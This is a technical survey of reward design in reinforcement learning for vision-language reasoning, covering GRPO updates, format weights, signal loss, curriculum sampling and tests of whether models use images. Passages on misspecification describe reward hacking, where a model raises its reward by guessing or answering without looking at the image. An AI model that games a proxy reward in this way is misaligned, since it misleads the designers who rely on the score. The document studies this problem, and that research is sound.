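# Outcome-only and richer rewards in reinforcement learning for vision-language reasoning

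## How vision-language models are trained with rewards

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video together with text and produces text. VLMs answer questions about charts, solve geometry problems from their diagrams and count objects in photographs. Since early 2025, many researchers have taught them to reason by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, an automatic check scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) treats "rule-based" and "verifiable" rewards as synonyms.

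Researchers disagree about what the reward should measure. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or final product. Richer rewards also give credit for a required layout, sound intermediate steps, reasoning that describes the image correctly, or an answer that follows from the reasoning. The argument for them is that a model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning or without using the image. The risk is that a model may learn to raise each added score without doing the task better. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to the largest systems.

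### From an image to a scored answer

In a typical VLM, a vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a language model processes these together with the tokens (words or word fragments) of the question. The language model then generates a response one token at a time, sampling each token from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and the response so far, so the same image and question can yield different responses.

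The training prompt specifies a fixed format for responses. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its final answer inside another, so that a program could extract the answer and compare it with the stored correct one. A rollout is one complete response, including both the reasoning and the answer. The verifier is the rule or model that determines whether a rollout earns the reward.

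When the task is to name a plant species, the verifier in *Visual-RFT* gives 1 for the right species and 0 for anything else. Finding objects in a photograph has no single right string, so the verifier gives partial credit. It matches the model's proposed boxes with the true boxes and averages their overlap, then adds a term that rewards high stated confidence in boxes that match and low confidence in boxes that do not. In both tasks, the only reward for the reasoning is for placing it inside its tags.

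The score also doesn't indicate which part of the model should improve. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a two-billion-parameter VLM once with the vision encoder fixed and once with the language model fixed. In both runs, accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations, rose from 55.6% to above 65%, while the written reasoning stayed short and trivial.

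### One update, step by step

The standard algorithm in this area is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text mathematics. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained.) An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to estimate how well a response is going. GRPO does not use this second network and instead compares each rollout's reward with the rewards of the other rollouts for the same question.

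Take a bar chart of yearly sales and the question of how much higher sales were in 2023 than in 2021. The correct answer is 40. The model writes four rollouts, A to D, which end in 40, 40, 25 and 60, and the verifier gives them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO turns the reward $R_i$ of each rollout into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

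Here the group size $G$ is 4. The mean reward is 0.5, so the differences from the mean are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so the update will make A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

When answers are scored 0 or 1, the advantages depend only on the fraction $p$ of the group that is right. A right rollout gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. If one rollout in eight is right, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so a right rollout has a larger effect on the model when right rollouts are rare. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases, since advantages grow as the spread of rewards in a group shrinks.

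The advantages then enter the objective that training maximizes. Token $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$L_{i,t}=\min\big(A_i\,\rho_{i,t},\ A_i\,\bar\rho_{i,t}\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

and the objective is the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each rollout, then over the $G$ rollouts in the group, then over questions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability that the model now gives to a token, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout. It starts at 1. The clipped ratio $\bar\rho_{i,t}$ is the same number, except that it cannot fall below $1-\varepsilon$ or rise above $1+\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. For a token in rollout A, with advantage +1, the objective grows as the token becomes more likely, but only until the ratio reaches 1.2. Past that point the clipped value takes over and there is nothing more to gain. For a token in rollout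 C the gain stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the model. It matters only when the model takes several steps on the same batch. DeepSeekMath made one update per batch, which leaves the ratio at 1, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), split each batch of 8,192 rollouts into 16 parts and updated on them in turn.

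Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so in rollout A the words that pick out the right bar are weighted the same as a stock phrase such as "let me think". In *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) see this as the main weakness of GRPO on images, because the update does not distinguish tokens that report what is in the picture from tokens that reason about it.

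The last term, $\beta D_{i,t}$, is an optional penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before training. With $r$ for the reference model's probability of the token divided by the current model's, the penalty is

$$D_{i,t} = r - \log r - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It is usually gentle. If training has doubled a token's probability and $\beta$ is 0.04, the value that both DeepSeekMath and Zhou and colleagues used, the pull back is about a fiftieth of the push from an advantage of 1. DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps, so its penalty measured recent drift and not the distance from the start. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on text mathematics with tools, leaves the penalty out.

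GRPO can only reinforce outputs that the model already produces some of the time. In DeepSeekMath, training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, but not the chance that at least one of those samples was right. The model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but there was little sign that it could solve new ones.

### What goes into the reward

Most of the rewards in this literature fit one weighted sum:

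$$R_i = w_{\text{ans}}R_i^{\text{ans}} + w_{\text{fmt}}R_i^{\text{fmt}} + w_{\text{proc}}R_i^{\text{proc}} + w_{\text{grd}}R_i^{\text{grd}}$$

The answer term is the outcome reward. The format term rewards putting the reasoning and answer in the required structure. The process term rewards good intermediate steps or actions, and its score often comes from a process reward model (PRM), a separate model trained to judge steps. The grounding term rewards reasoning that correctly describes or locates what is in the image. Some methods add a consistency term, which rewards reasoning that leads to the stated answer. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any factor common to all of them.

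DeepSeekMath also tried a version with a separate score for each step instead of a single summed reward. This version normalizes the step scores across the whole group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores of all steps that end at or after that token. Other methods normalize each kind of reward separately before adding them up.

Strictly, "outcome-only" should mean that every weight except the first is zero, but few papers use it that way. DeepSeek-R1 describes its reward as "solely based on the correctness of final predictions" and then adds a format reward of equal weight. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* mentions only the accuracy reward, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise. In a table of DeepSeek-R1 replications in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), nearly every entry lists both accuracy and format. The early VLM experiments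 also combined the two: Zhou and colleagues gave one point for each, and Liu and colleagues added the terms without weights. Jiang and colleagues weight the answer at 0.95 and the format at 0.05, both for their own method and for the plain GRPO baseline. For tasks with a single right answer, format therefore makes up 5% to 50% of the maximum reward in these baselines.

The difference is large enough to reverse the direction of an update. Suppose rollout B in the chart example has the right answer but omits the tags, the other three rollouts include them, and the verifier can still find B's answer. The advantages are then as follows.

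| Rollout | Answer | Tags | Answer only | 0.95 answer, 0.05 format | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | yes | +1.00 | +1.05 | +1.73 |
| B | right | no | +1.00 | +0.95 | −0.58 |
| C | wrong | yes | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| D | wrong | yes | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

If answer and format have equal weights, training discourages a correct answer without tags as much as a wrong answer with them. A small format weight avoids this, but only when the group contains both correct and wrong answers. If all four answers are wrong and only one rollout has tags, that rollout's advantage is +1.73 whether the format weight is 0.05 or 1, because only format varies within the group. When a paper reports that a richer reward beat an "outcome-only" baseline, the baseline usually rewards both answer and format, so the format weight is worth checking.

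### Where the method came from

The comparison of outcome and process supervision began in text mathematics. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, found that the two gave similar rates of wrong final answers on grade-school problems (23.5% for training on answers, 22.3% for imitating worked solutions). But among problems with a right final answer, reinforcement learning on answers alone, without worked solutions, left a mistake in the steps at least 12.4% of the time, against 3.8% for their best process-based method. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, then trained a process reward model (PRM) on 800,000 human labels of single steps. When used to pick the best of many sampled solutions, it got 78.2% of a set of harder competition problems right, clearly more than a reward model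 trained on final answers, but they did not train the solver itself on the PRM's scores. DeepSeekMath did train on step scores and also found them better than outcome scores. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used only rules for accuracy and format on reasoning tasks, on the ground that learned reward models of either kind are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Its first model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project, gives two further reasons for dropping PRMs: in general reasoning it is hard to define a step, and it is hard to judge whether a step is correct. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) thought that almost all reinforcement learning on language models that year might owe something to DeepSeek-R1's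 approach. By March 2025, Liu and colleagues had applied it to image classification and object detection, and Zhou and colleagues to spatial questions, where a two-billion-parameter base model went from 31.4% to 59.5% on CV-Bench. Ordinary supervised training on the same data reached 57.8%, and the base model had scored 0.16% on depth questions, far below guessing, so much of the gain probably came from the model learning to give a usable answer.

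### Misspecification, hacking and instability

DeepSeek preferred rules because of the risk of reward hacking. To define reward hacking, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective, which is what the designers want but cannot measure directly, from the proxy, which is the reward the verifier computes. The reward is misspecified whenever the proxy ranks responses differently from the true objective. Suppose rollout A reads both bars correctly and subtracts, while rollout B misreads both by the same amount and still gets 40. The designers would prefer A, but an answer check scores them equally, so the reward is misspecified even before training begins.

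Reward hacking occurs when a model exploits this gap to raise its reward without doing the intended task better, for instance by learning which differences are common in sales charts and guessing one. Wang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the true objective must get worse while the proxy improves. Much of the VLM literature also uses the term when real performance stays flat. This broader sense is more useful here, because a reward that rises while performance stays flat has already stopped measuring progress. Scoring the steps does not remove the problem. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a PRM is itself a learned verifier, so using one reintroduces, for steps, the vulnerability to gaming that rule-based checks were meant to remove for answers.

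Papers also report that training was "unstable", and they use the word for three different things.

Vanishing updates occur when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. If all four chart answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the group mean. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from that question on that step.

Oscillation means that reward or accuracy swings up and down from step to step without settling. Updates that are too large can cause it, which is one reason to clip. According to DeepSeek-R1, a low clipping limit cuts off the learning signal for many tokens and hurts performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

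Training collapse is a sharp and lasting fall in task performance or output quality. In *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that clipping lowers this risk too. In the run by Zhou and colleagues, the average response length dropped steeply at the start because training suppressed the base model's habit of producing HTML code. Length and accuracy then rose together, so the drop was not a collapse, although it could look like the start of one on a graph.

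## Rewarding only the correct answer

A right-or-wrong reward needs one stored answer per question and a program that compares it with the model's answer. It needs no human labels like the 800,000 that Lightman and colleagues collected to train their step scorer, and no second large model has to run during training. Experiments can therefore be small. In *Enhancing Multi-Modal LLMs Reasoning via Difficulty-Aware Group Normalization*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) improved a seven-billion-parameter VLM by several points on five benchmarks, using 2,100 geometry problems, eight GPUs and a reward of 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise.

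An exact comparison is also hard to exploit. If the answer is 40, the model earns nothing for 41, however persuasive its reasoning. But a random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and GRPO then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. In *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking*, the GLM-V team (2025) turned multiple-choice questions with a unique answer into fill-in-the-blank questions to prevent this. That does not help when the model reaches the right answer without using the image (see the next section).

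### What counts as correct

The GLM-V team, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained one model with 9 billion parameters and another with 106 billion (12 billion of them active at a time). The tasks ranged from physics problems to operating a computer through screenshots, so the team wrote a separate check for each kind of task. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer to a sum, but only one of them can be the correct transcription of a label. Five of the checks work as follows.

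| Task | Check | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Numbers must match within a tolerance; other answers go to exact matching or a language-model judge | 0 or 1 |
| Reading text in images | Edits needed to reach the true text, divided by the length of the longer text, subtracted from 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Locating objects | Share of boxes that overlap the true box by more than a threshold | 0 to 1 |
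| Operating a screen | Right action, plus overlap with the right area | graded |
| Questions about video | Exact match, or a language-model judge of meaning | 0 or 1 |

These are all outcome rewards. The model puts its final answer between two special markers, and the check ignores everything outside them. The full system also gives a low score to responses that mix long stretches of Chinese and English or repeat large blocks of text, and it uses a learned reward model to score open-ended tasks that have no stored answer. Every check has to be sound, because a weak one in a single domain can derail a whole run, as happened with a GLM-V run described in a later section.

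Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL also uses models as judges, according to a reader's summary in Korean, *(모델 요약) Qwen3-VL Technical Report (paper)*, which lists a formatting reward together with scores from Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct or Qwen3. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) lists joint reinforcement learning on text and images among its main techniques.

Academic recipes are simpler. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) weighted the answer at 0.9 and the format at 0.1. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 for a right answer and 0.5 for the right format, and deducted up to 0.3 as a response approached the length limit. Li and colleagues used no format or length terms, so their results are the most direct measure of the effect of an answer check alone.

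### How much it gains

In *MMR1*, Leng, Wang and colleagues also scored answers only as right or wrong, using a smaller model already trained on worked solutions. The table gives average accuracy in percent before and after plain GRPO for the four academic experiments.

| Experiment | Starting model | Reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answer | 53.3 | 56.9 |
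| Leng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B, after supervised training | Answer | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Answer, format, length | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after supervised training | Answer, format | 49.4 | 51.1 |

The gains run from 1.7 to 4.8 points. Only the differences within a row mean much, because each team chose its own benchmarks and scoring. On WeMath, a test of visual mathematics, the same untrained seven-billion-parameter model scores 34.5 in one of these papers and 63.1 in another.

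Some gains are larger. Zhang and colleagues reached 54.3 with group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO that clips each rollout as a whole instead of token by token. The GLM-V team reports improvements of up to 10.6% from reinforcement learning on its larger model. These gains are all still much smaller than the 28 points that Zhou and colleagues gained by starting from a base model that could hardly produce a usable answer.

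Supervised training can contribute more than the reward. On three mathematics benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues first raised a model's average score from 45.3 to 56.3 by training it to imitate solutions, most of them from a much larger model. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.3.

### How the signal runs out

As the model improves, a right-or-wrong reward produces fewer and fewer updates. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and training samples eight independent rollouts. All eight are right with probability $p^8$, and all eight are wrong with probability $(1-p)^8$. Either way the update vanishes, and the chance of that is

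$$u(p) = p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

The table shows this chance for groups of eight and, with the exponent changed, for larger groups.

| Chance of a right answer | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 32 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 5.8% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 3.4% |
| 0.98 | 85% | 72% | 52% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question that the model gets right 10% of the time is wasted as often as one it gets right 90% of the time. Larger groups keep many of the questions at 90% from being wasted, but far fewer at 98%. They also take longer to generate, and generating rollouts already takes up most of the training time in the GLM-V team's system.

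Calculating the share of wasted groups from average accuracy can underestimate it. Because $u$ is convex, a mixture of easy and hard questions wastes at least as many groups as a set in which every question has the average accuracy. In the extreme case, a model that always solves nine questions out of ten and never solves the tenth has an average accuracy of 90%, but every group is wasted.

This happens early in training. In a pilot run by the GLM-V team, the model exceeded 90% accuracy on more than half of all prompts after 200 steps. With groups of eight answers, at least 43% of the groups for those prompts would be uniform because every answer would be correct. Those groups would make up more than a fifth of the batch, not counting uniform groups from questions that are too hard.

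In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of signal directly, though in text-only mathematics. As they trained a seven-billion-parameter language model with a right-or-wrong reward, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, peaked at 46.3% at step 750 and then fell to 43.0% by step 1,090. They attribute both the plateau and the decline to the missing signal. This explains the plateau better than the decline, because rollouts with zero advantage don't update the model. The decline more likely came from the groups that still produced updates, or from training on the same 20,000 problems eight times.

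Graded rewards, such as the one for reading text, rarely give every answer in a group the same score, so their updates seldom vanish. But dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate trivial differences. If half of a group scores 0.95 and the other half 0.94, their advantages become +1 and −1, the same as if half the answers had been wrong.

### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

The obvious remedy is to spend rollouts on questions the model sometimes gets right, which the GLM-V team does with curriculum sampling. Before training, several existing models attempt every question, and the team combines their success rates with human ratings to sort the questions into tiers from very easy to very hard. During training, the team updates the tiers using the current model's results, and the sampler continually shifts towards the middle tiers. The team says this speeds up learning and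 consistently improves the final model.

It also oversamples. If a fraction $f$ of the groups in the last step were uniform, the next step needs about $1/(1-f)$ times as many questions to fill the batch with useful ones, or 2.5 times as many when $f$ is 60%. The team smooths this ratio with a moving average, generates all the rollouts at once and keeps the questions on which right and wrong answers are closest to balanced. Fixing the number of questions in advance makes it easier to spread the work over many machines.

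A third remedy deals with rollouts that hit the length limit in the middle of their reasoning. These have no answer, so they normally score 0 even if the reasoning was sound. On hard questions this wastes rollouts and adds noise to the reward. The GLM-V team inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, which prompts the model to answer from its reasoning so far, and scores that answer as usual. The model also learns to answer after any amount of thinking.

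Leng and colleagues turned the choice of questions into a formula. Their variance-aware sampling gives each question the score

$$\alpha\,p(1-p) + \beta\,d,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of rollouts that are right and $d$ measures how much the rollouts differ in wording. The first term is the variance of a right-or-wrong reward, which is 0.25 at $p=0.5$, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.98. Half of each batch comes from sampling in proportion to this score, and the other half is random so that training still covers the whole dataset. They also prove that the expected improvement from one small update is at least proportional to the reward variance. The proof is less informative than it sounds, because it assumes that the squared gradient is itself at least proportional to that variance, which is most of the conclusion.

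The measured benefit is modest. On the three-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO averaged 51.8 and variance-aware sampling 52.9. Ablations, run with fewer rollouts and other settings, show how much depends on the details:

- Weighting only the correctness term gave 51.2, only the diversity term 51.0, and a mix of 0.8 and 0.2 gave 52.3.
- Refreshing the scores every 14 steps gave 52.3, but every 56 steps gave 50.9.
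- Going from 8 rollouts to 32 changed the average from 51.7 to 51.6.

These results span 1.4 points, more than the 1.1-point gap between the method and plain GRPO. The training curves are more encouraging, since updates were larger and accuracy on held-out questions rose faster than with random sampling.

Zhang and colleagues found that such remedies can hurt performance. Their curriculum ordered questions from easy to hard by another model's success rates, and it lowered the final average from 54.3 to 52.5. This scheme was cruder than the GLM-V team's, which follows the model's own progress, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also tried decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization (DAPO), a GRPO variant that discards uniform groups. With eight rollouts per question, DAPO lowered the model's score from 49.4 to 45.6, and training collapsed.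 With sixteen rollouts, DAPO reached 48.9, still below the starting score, while GRPO reached 51.1.

The order reversed when training started from a weaker model. DAPO with eight rollouts rose from 46.7 to 49.2, while GRPO reached only 47.6. DAPO also changes the clipping and how the loss is averaged over tokens, so these runs cannot isolate the effect of discarding uniform groups. They do show that filling every batch with usable groups doesn't guarantee a better model.

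### Groups that are almost uniform

A group with seven right answers and one wrong one still produces an update, but it is lopsided: the wrong rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each right one only +0.38. As accuracy rises, more groups produce no update, and many of the rest depend heavily on a single rollout. Li and colleagues argue that this problem is worse for VLMs than for text models because errors can come from misreading the image as well as from faulty reasoning, which makes lopsided groups more common.

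Their method, Durian, keeps each question's own mean but divides by a standard deviation pooled over many questions of similar difficulty. If half of the pooled rollouts are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the lone wrong rollout gets −1.75 instead of −2.65. If all eight rollouts in a group are right, they still get zero, so Durian doesn't prevent vanished updates.

It measures difficulty in two ways. For the image, it computes how evenly the variation in the vision encoder's patch features spreads over different directions, and counts a more even spread as a more complex image. For the reasoning, it uses the probability that the model assigned to its own responses. The final advantage is a weighted sum of the ordinary GRPO advantage and the two pooled versions.

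Durian raised the average from 56.9 with plain GRPO to 59.2, and from 57.3 to 59.3 when added to DAPO. Pooling by reasoning difficulty alone gave 58.4. The average improvement of 11.3% that Li and colleagues report is relative to the untrained model, and plain training accounts for more than half of it. In the same comparison, NoisyRollout, which uses data augmentation instead of rescaling, also reached 59.2 with the same number of training problems.

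### One score for every token

An answer check returns only one number per rollout, so GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Training therefore separates helpful tokens from harmful ones only over many rollouts. If a stock phrase appears equally often in right and wrong responses, its updates roughly cancel. A misread bar appears mostly in wrong responses, so training makes that misreading less likely. (The discussion of rewards for individual steps covers a proof that comparing rollouts this way contains an implicit process reward.) The process is noisy, and each response that misreads the chart but still reaches the correct answer reinforces the misreading.

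The check also gives a short right answer the same reward as a long one, yet response length changes a great deal during training. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice, changing only the loss function. Responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO. Accuracy rose in both runs, from 39.2 to 44.0 with GRPO and to 43.6 with GSPO, so the GSPO run improved without the growth in length that many researchers take as a sign of growing reasoning ability. The length penalty cannot explain why the GSPO responses shrank, because it starts only at 3,584 tokens, close to the limit of 4,096.

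They trace the difference to how the loss averages over tokens. Both algorithms divide a rollout's contribution by its length. If two right answers each have an advantage of +1, every token gets a weight of 1/100 in a 100-token answer but only 1/400 in a 400-token one, so training reinforces the short answer more strongly per token. It also discourages short wrong answers more strongly per token than long ones. Training therefore favours shorter answers when the model is often right and longer ones when it is often wrong.

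In GRPO, the effects of right and wrong rollouts roughly balance, and Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias small. GSPO clips whole rollouts, and with the usual looser upper limit it discards more wrong rollouts than right ones, so right answers dominate the update and responses get shorter. Their algorithm, LUSPO, multiplies each rollout's contribution by its length, which cancels the division by length.

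LUSPO averaged 45.6, against 44.0 for GRPO. Most of that lead comes from LogicVista, where it gained 7.2 points; over the other five benchmarks the lead is about 0.4. The GLM-V team found no clear benefit from another way of removing the bias against long responses, averaging over all tokens in the batch. Mean reward was barely different from that with averaging within each rollout, which was more stable.

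Response length also depends on the training questions. GSPO shortened responses when Liu, Yin and colleagues trained on ViRL39K, a collection of visual questions from science, charts and other subjects. When they added 17,000 text-only mathematics problems, each paired with a blank image, responses grew longer instead. They attribute the increase to the harder reasoning these problems require. The longer responses did not raise the average score on the visual benchmarks, which was 43.6 in both cases.

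## Correct answers reached without using the image

An answer check gives full reward for a right answer even if the model didn't use the image. Sometimes the text already contains everything the model needs. *Thinking with Deltas* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question on ammonia synthesis that a student could answer from chemistry alone. In other cases the model guesses correctly. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to find the area of a shaded parallelogram in a square with a perimeter of 20. Without the picture, a trained model calculated a side of 5 and took the shaded part to be half the square, or 12.5. That was not among the options, so the model chose 25, which was right.

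### How often text is enough

Popular training sets contain many questions that models can answer without the image. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) removed the images from a sample of ViRL39K, the collection of visual questions that Liu, Yin and colleagues trained on. On questions without answer options, Google's Gemma-3 answered 43.0% correctly with the image and 31.2% without it. The accuracy of InternVL3-9B, another open model, fell from 26.9% to 13.0%.

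Geometry problems are harder to answer without the image. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced the diagrams in Geometry3K, a set of about 3,000 problems, with blank images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got 9.7% right before reinforcement training, which is enough to train on. If the model had the same 9.7% chance on every question, 40% of groups of five rollouts would contain a right answer and produce an update. The real share is lower because the successes cluster on certain questions.

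Benchmarks have the same weakness. According to *MIRAGE* (2026), models keep on average 70–80% of their reported accuracy without any images, and medical benchmarks are the most susceptible. Raw percentages like these give credit for guessing, so Ye and colleagues subtract it:

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing. For an untrained three-billion-parameter model, the raw ratio is 83% on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and 85% on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a test of diagram-based mathematics. The correction lowers these ratios to 27% and 66%. On MMStar, it lowers the ratio from 47% to roughly zero.

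### Removing the image at test time

Researchers blank out images in two kinds of experiments that are easy to confuse. Blanking images at test time shows whether a trained model needs them to answer. Blanking them during training, then testing with real images, shows whether the model needed images in training to improve.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViRL39K with real images, then tested it on six benchmarks with the real image, with a plain black or white image, and with text only. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

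| Training method | Real image | Blank image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO model kept 96% of its average score with blank images and 94% with no image. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and photographs, blank images raised the DAPO model's score from 61.9 to 65.4. Gao and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards turn models into "blind reasoners".

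There are two reasons to doubt this. Gao and colleagues did not test the untrained model without images, so their result cannot show that training caused the problem. Zhang, Peng and colleagues also got a very different result from nearly the same test. When they blanked the images, the score of their GRPO-trained model of the same size fell from 53.5 to 30.7 over four benchmarks. On MathVista, its score fell from 70.0 to 33.4, whereas the score of Gao and colleagues' GRPO model fell only from 65.5 to 64.8.

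The 94% figure looks like an outlier. The two teams used different training data and scoring, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. About 46% of the questions in the standard version of MathVista have no answer options. To score 64.8 without images, a model would need to get nearly a quarter of those right even if it answered every multiple-choice question correctly. The untrained three-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues tested got 11.5% right.

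Zhang, Peng and colleagues also ran the missing control, testing the untrained model with blank images. Its score fell from 50.9 to 29.2, so it kept 57% of its score, the same share as the trained model. Training on geometry problems improved the model without making it any less dependent on images.

Even a reliable blank-image score doesn't show whether a model uses an image when one is present, because a model that can answer without an image may still use one it is given. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone doesn't show this either. Swapping the image for a different one is a more direct test because it shows whether the answer changes with the image.

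*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested whether models relied on the image when answering 400 medical questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks. It compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions further trained with right-or-wrong rewards, one on text-only medical questions and the other on questions with images. Each model answered every question with its original image, with a gray image, and with a random image from the same benchmark.

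| Model | Real image | Gray image | Wrong image | Answers that change with the wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained with images | 58.8% | 46.2% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

The model trained with images became slightly more accurate, but its answers depended less on which image it saw. The pattern is clearest on PMC-VQA, the benchmark its training questions came from. Its accuracy there rose from 50% to 57% with real images and from 29% to 48% with gray ones, so much of what it learned works without the image.

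A question such as "Is the liver normal?" has the same answer for many different livers, so an answer can stay the same even when the model uses the image. Zafar and colleagues' claim that the model ignored the image entirely in the roughly 60% of answers that stayed the same is therefore too strong. The samples are also small enough that the overall gain of 2.3 points amounts to nine questions. On one benchmark, the text-trained model scored nine points higher with wrong images than with right ones, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero.

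A model's written reasoning does not show whether it used the image. All three models described visual findings in 68–74% of their responses. In 38–43% of all responses, they described visual findings but gave the same answer for the right image and the wrong one.

### Removing images during training

Ye and colleagues combined both experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K with real diagrams, gray canvases or no image, rewarding only correct answers. They then tested each version with real diagrams and with gray canvases. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three training runs.

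| Images during training | Tested with real images | Tested with gray images |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| Real | 41.3 | 10.9 |
| Gray | 30.0 | 10.4 |
| None | 31.2 | 10.5 |

Training without images produced more than half of the gain from normal training. But this gain almost disappeared when the test images were gray, so the models trained without images did use images at test time.

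Training without images can raise a model's score on diagram problems even if the model still needs the diagrams to solve them. As a simplified example, suppose a model reads 60% of diagrams correctly and reasons correctly from 30% of those, so it solves 18% of the problems. If training without images raises the reasoning rate to 50%, the model solves 30%, although it reads diagrams no better than before.

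Blind training recovers more of the gain in larger models. Ye and colleagues found that training with gray canvases instead of images recovered 52% of the gain in a three-billion-parameter model and 78% in a seven-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Peng and colleagues found a similar pattern. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a blind-trained model ahead of one trained with images. They wrote 1,000 physics problems in four versions each, gradually moving the information from the text into the image. In the last version, the whole problem is a single picture with a handwritten question. For training, they used about 8,000 other problems that GPT-5-mini had classified as unsolvable without their images.

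| Experiment | Model | Untrained | Real images in training | Blank images in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues, four benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.7 | 44.7 | 42.3 |
| Zhang, Peng and colleagues, four benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Xiang and colleagues, problems as text | Qwen3-VL-4B | 9.9 | 18.3 | 20.9 |
| Xiang and colleagues, problems as pictures | Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.4 | 10.8 | 13.0 |

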